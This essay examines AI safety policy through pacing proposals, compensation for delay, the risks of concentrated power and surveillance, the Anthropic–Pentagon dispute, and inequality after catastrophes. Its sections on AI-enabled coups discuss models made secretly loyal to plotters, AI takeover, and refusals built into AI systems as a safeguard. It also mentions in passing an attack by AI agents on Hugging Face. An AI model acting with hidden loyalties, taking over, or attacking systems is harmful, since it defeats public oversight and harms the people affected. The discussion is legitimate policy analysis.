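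In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader made the more fundamental objection that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems", and predicted that people would quote it in support of faster development anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström classes the paper as support for faster development, a position he regards as abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the discussion that he was examining only the interests of people alive now and wouldn't endorse that standpoint as the whole of ethics. His preface to the online version also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

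The paper is most useful for showing that a delay harms people even when it is the right decision. It gives much weaker support for any particular date, because the results depend on guesses about the initial risk and how fast safety work would reduce it.

### The calls to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that society might need time to "harden", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

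The letter calls for the ability to slow research, not for a halt. Some signatories had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing research could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing AI's growing role in its own development and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. Now, he wrote, "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time to align AI systems with human values, study how they work and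 test them more thoroughly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would admit independent evaluators and give them access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

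Some people think a year or two would be far too short. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan under which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown and spread development over perhaps a decade. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than shows, that careful developers can make AI safe enough.

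Who gains from a delay depends heavily on its length. By the rough estimate above, a two-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 3.3 percentage points to be worthwhile for the average American, and by 5.4 for someone who consumes a tenth as much. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 at one in ten. If a two-year delay halved that risk, the American would gain and the poorer person would roughly break even. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 17 points for the American and 27 for the poorer person, so it would make sense only to people who think the danger is much greater than Coxon does.

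These figures exaggerate the harm of the delay because they treat it as a complete loss of AI-driven growth. Amodei's plan would delay the newest models, but farmers, clinics and small businesses could keep adopting existing ones. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that poor countries have little money for building AI but can still gain by using it. A short delay to the newest models may harm these countries less than a shortage of electricity or skilled staff. The harm would be much greater if the delay held back a medical breakthrough.

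A slowdown might also fail to reduce the danger. Bostrom lists ways in which this could happen:

- Development moves to less careful companies or countries, or into secret programmes.
- An exemption for national security shifts work from civilian to military projects.
- Chips and methods keep improving during the pause, and AI then advances explosively when it ends.

The world would then bear the cost of waiting without getting the protection, and people with little time or money would bear the most.

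### Consultation and compensation

The July letter's only request is to the US government. One signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, wrote that as a foreign national he saw an American-backed effort as vital to everyone's prosperity. He may be right, but AI company employees are not representative of the people who would wait. The second step of Amodei's plan depends mainly on the few democratic countries with frontier developers, above all the United States.

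President Trump objected to a slowdown because he didn't want to lose the American lead, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that other countries may have less influence over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. China's state-run Global Times attacked the proposal from the opposite side, charging that Amodei wanted to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

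Amodei gave critics some grounds for suspicion when he urged Washington to further restrict China's access to chips and wrote that any global decision on pacing, especially in the near term, should protect the lead of the United States and its allies. If a slowdown keeps countries in their current order, those that are behind will wait longer and remain behind.

The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Ethiopia, met in New Delhi the same weekend. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) reports that their declaration emphasised growth and wider access to AI, along with safety. Many developing countries hope AI will let them skip stages of development, as they did when they got mobile phones before landlines. Global Times' *Bridging digital gap to be decisive factor in global AI competition* cites a World Bank report that AI could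 let them achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Concern about access doesn't rule out concern about the danger, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, also backed Amodei's call for outside checks and government oversight.

Nobody consulted countries outside the AI race about the present pace of development either. A handful of companies set it by competing with each other. Amodei argues that a slower pace would give society more time to deliberate, which could benefit these countries, but only if someone uses the time to consult them.

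Compensating people who lose from a delay could cost little. Suppose a one-year delay cuts the risk of extinction by two percentage points and lowers later incomes by 10%. With *v* = 6, the average American values the extra safety at 12% of their yearly consumption and gains 2% overall, or about $800 a year. Someone who consumes $4,000 a year, with *v* = 3.7, values the same safety at 7.4% and loses 2.6%, or about $100 a year. The American could fully compensate seven such people and still be better off. In practice, the payment would need a formula and reliable payers, as the ozone fund has.

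Money would do less for people who are old or seriously ill, because they might die before the delay ends. Faster medical progress during the delay would be the best compensation for them. Specialised medical AI tools may carry far less risk than a general superintelligence, so a slowdown policy could exempt or even fund these tools. Bostrom calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

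## Control of the technology by a few

Any agreement to slow AI down needs someone to enforce it. An inspectorate that can enter every data centre protects the public from reckless developers, but the public then depends on the inspectorate's good behaviour. In the same way, the public depends on the good behaviour of a laboratory that holds the only permitted copy of the strongest model, and of the owner of an AI system that does exactly what its owner tells it to.

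### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that other countries would learn to build them. A group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drafted an American proposal to prevent the bombs from spreading. The group doubted that inspections would work if every country ran its own nuclear plants, because inspectors can't see whether a government intends to use a plant for reactor fuel or for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant owned by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

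The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the UN in June. The new authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the control system was working.

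A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Inspectors would have entered Soviet mines and factories while the Americans still had the bomb under Baruch's order, whereas Gromyko's would have had the Americans give it up with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building one.

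The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The UN commission that considered the plan had 12 members, and the Soviet Union could count only on Poland. In December the other ten voted for the plan, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan then stalled in the Security Council. An authority with a similar membership could have decided how much nuclear power the Soviet Union could have and punished it for disobeying. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any terms. But even a Soviet government that sincerely wanted disarmament would have had these reasons to distrust the authority.

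The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the international authority's nuclear plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would still have plants on theirs. This would have protected the large countries from each other, but it offered little to a country with no plant. It would also have done nothing to stop the authority from abusing its powers with the large countries' consent.

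### A single project for advanced AI

Some proposals for AI resemble the Baruch Plan. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, while everyone else observed a moratorium. Other proposals resemble the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme of this kind to develop AI that could match people at most mental work.

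A single project could reduce racing, since a laboratory without rivals can spend an extra six months on tests without falling behind. But a national project ends only the race within one country, and might speed up the race with others. If the United States announced a Manhattan Project for AI, China would probably start one too.

The argument about security is stronger. Suppose four laboratories each have a 5% chance a year of losing their best model to thieves. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory with equally good security. The single laboratory would be a more attractive target, but a government could guard one site better than four.

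A drawback of having a single project is that nobody is in a position to check it. Rival laboratories can test each other's claims, hire each other's whistle-blowers and supply courts or opposition parties with AI that is nearly as good. But having more projects also increases the number of people who could try to seize power. Suppose the leaders of any one project have a 2% chance a year of trying, and that nobody could stop the leaders of a single project. With four projects, the chance that someone tries is 7.8% a year, so four are safer than one only if the others would stop at least about three-quarters of attempts. Rivals with similar abilities might well manage that, but rivals a year behind might not.

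*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which insiders capture a merged AI project. Fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president wants to block the company's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he drops the idea. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such a capture is, but it illustrates a weakness in voting rules, because a member who supplies the information the others vote on doesn't need a majority to get its way.

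Rose Hadshar, who studies concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought, is sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and worries about putting all AI development into one international institution. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that she prefers a model based on Intelsat, the international body that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. An international body would set the terms but give contracts to several competing developers. Many countries would have a say, and no laboratory would have a monopoly.

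Intelsat's history also suggests a limit to this safeguard, because votes depended on investment and the American member started with a share of about 61%. Laboratories that all depend on one customer might also be reluctant to expose its abuses, and would still have some reason to race each other for the next contract.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A government could instead leave development to many laboratories and watch them all. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that it might have to watch everybody else as well. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could build an atomic bomb in a kitchen. Atomic bombs turned out to be difficult to make, but nobody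 knew that before scientists had done the research.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups, no institution can reliably stop states, and people's motives vary so much that for almost any weapon, someone would use it. He therefore discusses preventive policing as a remedy for dangers such as a bomb that can be made in a kitchen, and global governance as a remedy for dangers that arise between states, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

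The policing would have to be almost perfect. Let *N* be the number of people who could cause a disaster, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* the share of attempts that the police stop. The chance of at least one disaster in *t* years is

$$1 - e^{-Np(1-s)t}$$

Suppose a million people have the means to cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. Without policing, the chance of a disaster is 63% a year. Police who stop 99% of attempts cut this to 1% a year, but the risk over a century is still 63%. To keep the risk for the whole century near 1%, they would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

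Bostrom illustrates what this might take with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for signs of a forbidden activity, and officials review whatever it flags. He doesn't recommend building it. He warns that a despotic government could use such surveillance to entrench itself, that a majority could use it to enforce its morals, and that global institutions might also be oppressive. He writes that even if the hypothesis is true, the case for these remedies depends on whether their benefits outweigh such dangers.

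The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2018 that a single mistake by a world government could be fatal for everyone, whereas separate societies can survive each other's mistakes. In a 2021 Aeon essay, the philosopher Émile Torres cited Bostrom's surveillance proposal as an example of how concern for humanity's distant future can justify extreme measures. Torres somewhat understates Bostrom's warnings, but a government that wanted the surveillance tags could quote Bostrom's argument and leave out the warnings.

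The risk that governments will abuse surveillance is also better documented than the risk of a black ball. Many governments have spied on their opponents, but nobody can estimate the chance of a black ball, because it concerns technologies that don't exist yet. This makes a permanent system of universal surveillance hard to justify before anyone has identified the danger, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis, since one black ball could do more harm than all of those governments.

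### Emergency powers in ordinary times

A system that looks for a very rare crime will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a country of 100 million has ten would-be mass killers, and its monitoring system detects all ten but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. About 10,000 innocent people are then suspects, or 999 of every 1,000 people flagged. The agency running the system has to investigate them all, and in doing so learns about their debts, affairs and political friends.

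In most years the agency also cannot justify its budget by pointing to a catastrophe it prevented. Detectives could use its records to solve burglaries and murders, however, at almost no extra cost. A minister who denies them access will seem to be protecting a murderer. Use of the records can therefore expand without anyone planning to abuse them, but a government that wants to watch its opponents will already have the means to do so.

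In 2020 Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace Covid-19 infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. The new use was easy to sympathise with and the law restricted it, but people had joined under the original promise.

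American anti-terrorism law is a larger example. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave federal investigators wider power to search a property and tell the owner only later. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, investigators made 11,129 requests to use or extend this power in the 2013 financial year, of which 51 concerned terrorism. The law never limited the power to terrorism, but politicians had promoted it as a defence against terrorists.

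One safeguard is to have outsiders review the work of those who monitor the technology. Amodei's plan for pacing AI would put independent evaluators inside companies, and a monitoring agency could admit them too. But they would usually see only what the agency shows them, and secrecy prevents the public from judging their work. The American court that reviews foreign-intelligence surveillance in secret rejected 11 of about 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. That may be partly because officials dropped or rewrote weak requests first, but the public can't tell.

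Another safeguard is divided authority. Suppose an agency can open a person's records only with the consent of three separate bodies, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request. If they decide independently, all three will approve only 0.1% of such requests. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing an urgent and proper request, the agency will fail to get consent for 27% of those. Independence is also hard to preserve. If one president appoints the heads of all three bodies, the chance that all three approve an abusive request may be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

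For AI, narrowing what the agency watches probably helps more. A register of the largest data centres contains very little about ordinary people, so an official who misused it could harm some companies but couldn't blackmail an opposition leader. This works as long as dangerous models need huge data centres. If people could one day build them at home, the narrow register would no longer be enough, because the world would face something like Bostrom's hypothetical bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen.

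### The alignment trap

Much research on AI safety tries to make systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The "alignment trap", an argument that circulated online in 2024, is that success would also remove limits on the power of every tyrant so far. Stalin could never be sure which of his subordinates were loyal. The East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informants in 1989, in a country of some 16 million, and informants could lie or lose interest. Orders also went astray in large bureaucracies. A ruler whose AI systems could read everything and always obeyed would have none of these problems.

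Controllable AI is also easier to sell, so safety research may speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Supporters of the argument suggest that researchers consider keeping some safety methods private, or that slowing AI development may be wiser than making AI easier to control.

Critics reply that an AI nobody can control wouldn't leave power with the public. An AI capable enough to run a dictatorship might also be capable enough to take over for its own purposes, and the dictator would lose along with everyone else. Keeping safety methods private also might not stop anyone from building such systems. This reply is convincing, but it shows only that uncontrolled AI is no better than obedient AI, whose safety still depends on who gives the orders and who can stop them.

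Safety research also differs in whom it helps. Tests that expose dangerous behaviour mainly help outsiders, because they show the public and regulators what a system might do. Techniques that make a model follow one person's instructions more faithfully help that person most.

A human seizure of power might also make an AI takeover more likely. In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that people who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with enormous power and couldn't easily rely on other humans to keep it in check. If so, safeguards against people seizing power also provide some protection against misaligned AI.

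### Seizing power without cooperation

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove one of the oldest protections against a seizure of power: the need for many people to take part. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

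Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people to obey, and each has a 99% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number to ten, the chance rises to 90%. Real plots can survive some refusals, and soldiers often wait to see which side is winning, so the real difference is smaller. But a plotter who needs fewer people also has less persuading to do and less risk of a leak. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about large projects in general, with the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs about 1.5 million.

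Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone who helps build a system could make it secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve the public. A few senior people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies.

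Safety measures can do the most harm when they give a few people exclusive access to a technology. A developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, creates a group of insiders with abilities that others lack. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share frontier systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Hadshar would like legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have the best AI. Each extra user makes theft or misuse a little more likely, but a few hundred vetted users in parliaments and courts would add far less risk than a public release.

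They also propose audits for secret loyalties, which would require outside experts with deep access to the model. But a developer well ahead of everyone else might have systems that no outsider could assess. Hadshar also worries that such measures may move the danger from one party to another. For example, an audit that stops a company from hiding a loyalty in a military system does not stop a president from openly demanding that the system obey only the president.

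### Published rules and unlawful orders

Published rules on whom an AI system obeys would make it easier to spot a demand that the system help a few people concentrate power. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to refuse such help when the power is illegitimate, even if Anthropic asks for it. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, refusals by these systems could partly replace the ones people would have made.

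Reading a model's published rules isn't enough to verify that the model follows them. Anthropic's constitution also covers only the company's general models, and some specialised models follow other rules. The public may therefore be unable to read the rules for the government systems with the greatest potential for abuse.

A system may also be unable to tell whether an order is lawful. A plotter is unlikely to describe the plan honestly, and a model that refused whenever it was unsure could fail its users in a real emergency. A duty to refuse unlawful orders also does not protect anyone from abuses that the law allows. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gives the example of detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a picture of almost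 anyone's life, and a system that refused only unlawful orders would help to do this.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei wrote that statement on 26 February 2026, during a dispute over who decides what a military AI system will do. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, and was using Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. It considered the surveillance incompatible with democracy, but objected to the weapons mainly because current AI wasn't reliable enough.

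The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it wanted the right to use AI for "all lawful purposes", and its spokesman said that Anthropic's conditions could jeopardise military operations. The disagreement was therefore mainly about whether a supplier may rule out a use in advance. According to Amodei, officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use a law on essential production to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that together these threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

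On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the results conflict.

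In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers freely, but found that it had punished Anthropic for the company's public criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running on national security systems, so it couldn't tamper with them as the government feared.

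A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's narrower exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure how the model would behave. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges held that the law depends on what a supplier does and not why, though they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

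Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. If the ruling stands, a developer may lose its military business because its model refuses certain government orders. That would discourage developers from building in such refusals, which could replace a soldier's conscience as a safeguard.

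Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

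The Pentagon reasonably argues that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that lives could be lost if a weapon stops working because its supplier disapproves. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the appeals ruling because it kept private companies' opinions out of the chain of command. But limits on surveillance exist to protect citizens from the executive, so the executive can't be the only judge of them either.

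One company's refusal is also a weak protection. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to gain a hold over the state, as Davidson and colleagues hope, but it also makes it easier for the state to replace a company that refuses.

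The replacements may also have limits. OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon bar using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to principles the company published in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". If the Pentagon accepted these terms, its objection to Anthropic can't have been only about what the limits prohibited. Who interprets the limits, and whether the model itself enforces them, may have mattered more.

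Some politicians and campaigners blamed Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin said the dispute arose because Congress hadn't set clear limits on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). A letter to Congress, quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), argued that Americans shouldn't have to rely on a private company as the "last line of defense" for their constitutional rights. It asked Congress to require regular reports on the Pentagon's use of AI in classified systems. A law would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, so the Pentagon could no longer remove the limit by changing supplier. Enforcing the law would still require a Congress willing to act against a president of its own party, and courts with enough access to secret systems to know when someone had broken it.

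## Stability that preserves an existing order

Even if a safety measure works and nobody who runs it abuses their power, it could favour those already ahead, because a long peace gives them time to organise and their fortunes time to grow. If so, some of the inequality comes from stability itself, and redesigning a licence or an inspectorate would not remove it.

### Organised interests in stable societies

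In *Collective action*, Mancur Olson (2008) explains why a few firms can organise more easily than millions of customers. In an industry of two equal firms, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does for the industry, which may well be worth the cost. A consumer who lobbies on behalf of a million consumers gets only a millionth of the benefit, so consumers leave the lobbying to someone else.

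Large groups can organise if they have a way to reward members or punish people who stay out. A doctors' association can offer insurance and referrals, and a union can make membership a condition of the job, but the unemployed have nothing similar to offer each other. Professionals usually organised before workers did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones, so Olson concludes that collective action tends to favour the establishment and work against equality.

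Even groups that could organise need good leadership and a lot of time to do so. Olson therefore expects many organised groups only in societies that have been stable for decades, since war, revolution and dictatorship destroy them. He used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945 while Britain fell behind. By the same logic, if a licensing system for AI lasted 50 years, the licensed companies would have decades to learn how to shape it.

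Heckelman's *Explaining the rain* reviewed 25 years of tests of Olson's theory and found the evidence mixed but favourable on the whole. Most of these tests, however, relate stability to economic growth, and only a handful check directly whether interest groups accumulate. They also provide little evidence about inequality. Olson himself used union membership to measure organised interests, and found that older American states had more union members and slower growth. But unions often narrow pay gaps, so a society could become more equal as it accumulates interest groups, depending on which groups organise.

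### Wealth before and after great shocks

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2017) attributes every large fall in material inequality on record to mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse or plague. The world wars destroyed property, brought very high taxes and helped to spread voting rights and welfare states. Communist revolutions seized the property of the rich. When a state collapsed, the rich lost the offices and protection that had made them rich. But Scheidel finds that most wars had no consistent effect, and that civil wars in developing countries tend to widen inequality.

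The best early evidence comes from the Black Death, which killed about half of Europe's people in 1347–52. Historians measure the change with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Alfani, in *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, collects figures from tax records:

| City | Wealth Gini before or around the plague | Wealth Gini afterwards |
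|---|---|---|
| Prato | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) |
| Toulouse | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) |
| Esslingen | 0.755 (about 1350) | 0.627 (1450) |
| Albi | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) |

After the plague, workers were scarce, so wages rose and more people could afford land. Land also became easier to buy, because many families divided estates among heirs and some survivors had inherited more than they could farm. The effect lasted longer in some places than in others. Prato was more unequal by 1402 than before the plague, but across the areas with data, the richest 10% lost 15–20% of all wealth and recovered their old share only in the later seventeenth century, according to VoxEU's *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history*.

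The second large fall began with the First World War. The richest 10% held almost 90% of wealth in 1910 and 75% in 1950, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Alfani's research. *Inequality in history* (Alfani, 2024) finds that inequality kept falling until the mid-1970s but tended to grow in the rest of the past seven centuries. Alfani's longest records all come from Western countries, so they can't show whether this pattern holds elsewhere.

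### How a lead grows

If top fortunes grow faster than total wealth, their share rises every year. Suppose they start with 20% of all wealth and grow by 5% a year, while total wealth grows by 2%. After 30 years their share is

$$20\% \times \left(\frac{1.05}{1.02}\right)^{30} \approx 48\%$$

If total wealth was 100 units at the start, it is now 181, of which the top fortunes have 86 and everyone else has 95. Everyone else started with 80, so they have gained a little overall, but their wealth has been shrinking since about year 24 and would run out by year 56. These growth rates therefore can't continue forever, but they could do a lot of damage before they end.

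A yearly tax of 2.9% on the top fortunes would slow their growth to 2% and hold their share at 20%. If competition slowed their growth to 3% instead, their share would reach only 27% after 30 years. Unlike the tax, a shock would lower the share once without slowing its later growth. If a war halved the top fortunes in year 15 and spared everyone else's wealth, the top share would drop from 31% to 18%, but it would return to 28% by year 30.

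The share of wealth held by the rich has usually grown much more slowly than in this example. Johnson, in *The Embarrassment of Riches*, reports that the richest 10% in Western economies increased their share of wealth from 80% to 90% over the nineteenth century. At the example's growth rates, this would have taken four years. The share grows more slowly in practice because rich people spend some of their income, make bad investments and divide their estates. The gap in growth rates could be wider if the gains from advanced AI go mainly to the owners of machines, as Korinek thinks they may.

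### Plagues that did not level, and peaceful declines

The plague of 1630 killed about 35% of the people of northern Italy, yet inequality there kept rising. Alfani argues that this was because elites had adapted their institutions after the Black Death. For example, wealthy families increasingly used legal arrangements that kept an estate with one heir, so a wave of deaths no longer broke it up. Germany was an exception. According to Alfani, Gierok and Schaff in *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Germany, ca. 1300–1850*, the Thirty Years' War and the plague of 1627–29 reduced inequality there.

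Catastrophes don't reliably reduce wealth inequality, and institutions strongly influence whether they do. If institutions can keep inequality from falling after a plague, they can presumably also reduce it without one.

Latin America in the 2000s is the best-known recent case of inequality falling without a war or revolution. Brazil's Gini index for income fell from about 0.58 in 2001 to about 0.52 in 2014. More people had finished school, which reduced the wage advantage of the educated, and the government raised the minimum wage and paid cash benefits to poor families. Scheidel accepts that the region may be the most promising example of peaceful levelling, but calls the decline modest and doubts that it will last. It was smaller than the fall in Prato, although income and wealth figures aren't directly comparable.

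Inequality also fell in Finland between 1850 and 1900, apparently because growth reached poorer people. But a famine killed about 8% of Finns in the 1860s, so even this example isn't entirely free of catastrophe.

Scheidel's claim is hard to test after 1945, because he thinks the world wars and the fear of communism also changed policy in countries that stayed out of the fighting. Sweden was neutral in both wars and became one of the most equal countries in the world. On Scheidel's account, the wars may still have caused this, but it could also be the result of choices by Swedish voters and unions, and we can't observe how Sweden would have developed without the wars.

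The long record of stable, unequal societies also comes mostly from societies where poor people couldn't vote. Democracies with progressive taxes have existed for only about a century. They don't guarantee that inequality stays down, since it has grown again in many of them since about 1980. But Johnson puts the top 10%'s share of wealth today at 60–70%, well below its level before the First World War, so peace has not fully restored the earlier concentration of wealth.

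### The case for preventing shocks

Scheidel's history doesn't imply that preventing a catastrophe is unfair to the poor. Those who died in the Black Death gained nothing from higher wages. With the logarithmic utility that Jones uses, a year of life is worth about three years of consumption to someone who lives on $2,000 a year. For that person to accept a 50% chance of dying in a plague, their consumption would have to rise about 20-fold if they survived. By comparison, English labourers' real wages roughly doubled in the century after the Black Death.

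Measured inequality can also fall because poor people die. Alfani distinguishes redistribution towards the poor from what he calls "extermination of the poor", in which a disease kills poor people at a higher rate than rich people. Both can reduce the prevalence of poverty, but only redistribution makes any poor person better off.

In 1350, survivors of the Black Death could demand higher pay because landlords had no other source of labour. An AI catastrophe might not even raise survivors' wages, because the owners of the machines would need workers much less if AI could do most of the work.

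The history supports the weaker conclusion that if a safety measure prevents the shocks that used to break up fortunes, governments have to limit inequality deliberately, through taxes, competition policy and wider ownership. A measure that prevented war but also made those reforms impossible would be a much more serious problem.

### Lock-in by advanced technology

Besides war and plague, old orders have fallen because rulers died, officials lost faith in the system or foreign rivals developed better weapons. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI able to do all the mental work people can do could remove most of these causes. They think such AI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they don't claim that this will happen.

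| What has ended past orders | How AI might prevent it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die and their successors want something else | AI systems keep the original goals | Developers can give AI exactly those goals |
| Officials disobey or reinterpret orders | AI systems replace the officials | The systems stay loyal in situations nobody foresaw |
| Citizens rebel | AI monitors and polices them | No opponent can hide or get comparable AI |
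| A foreign rival becomes stronger | One institution holds most of the world's economic and military power | The other powers agree to this or lose |

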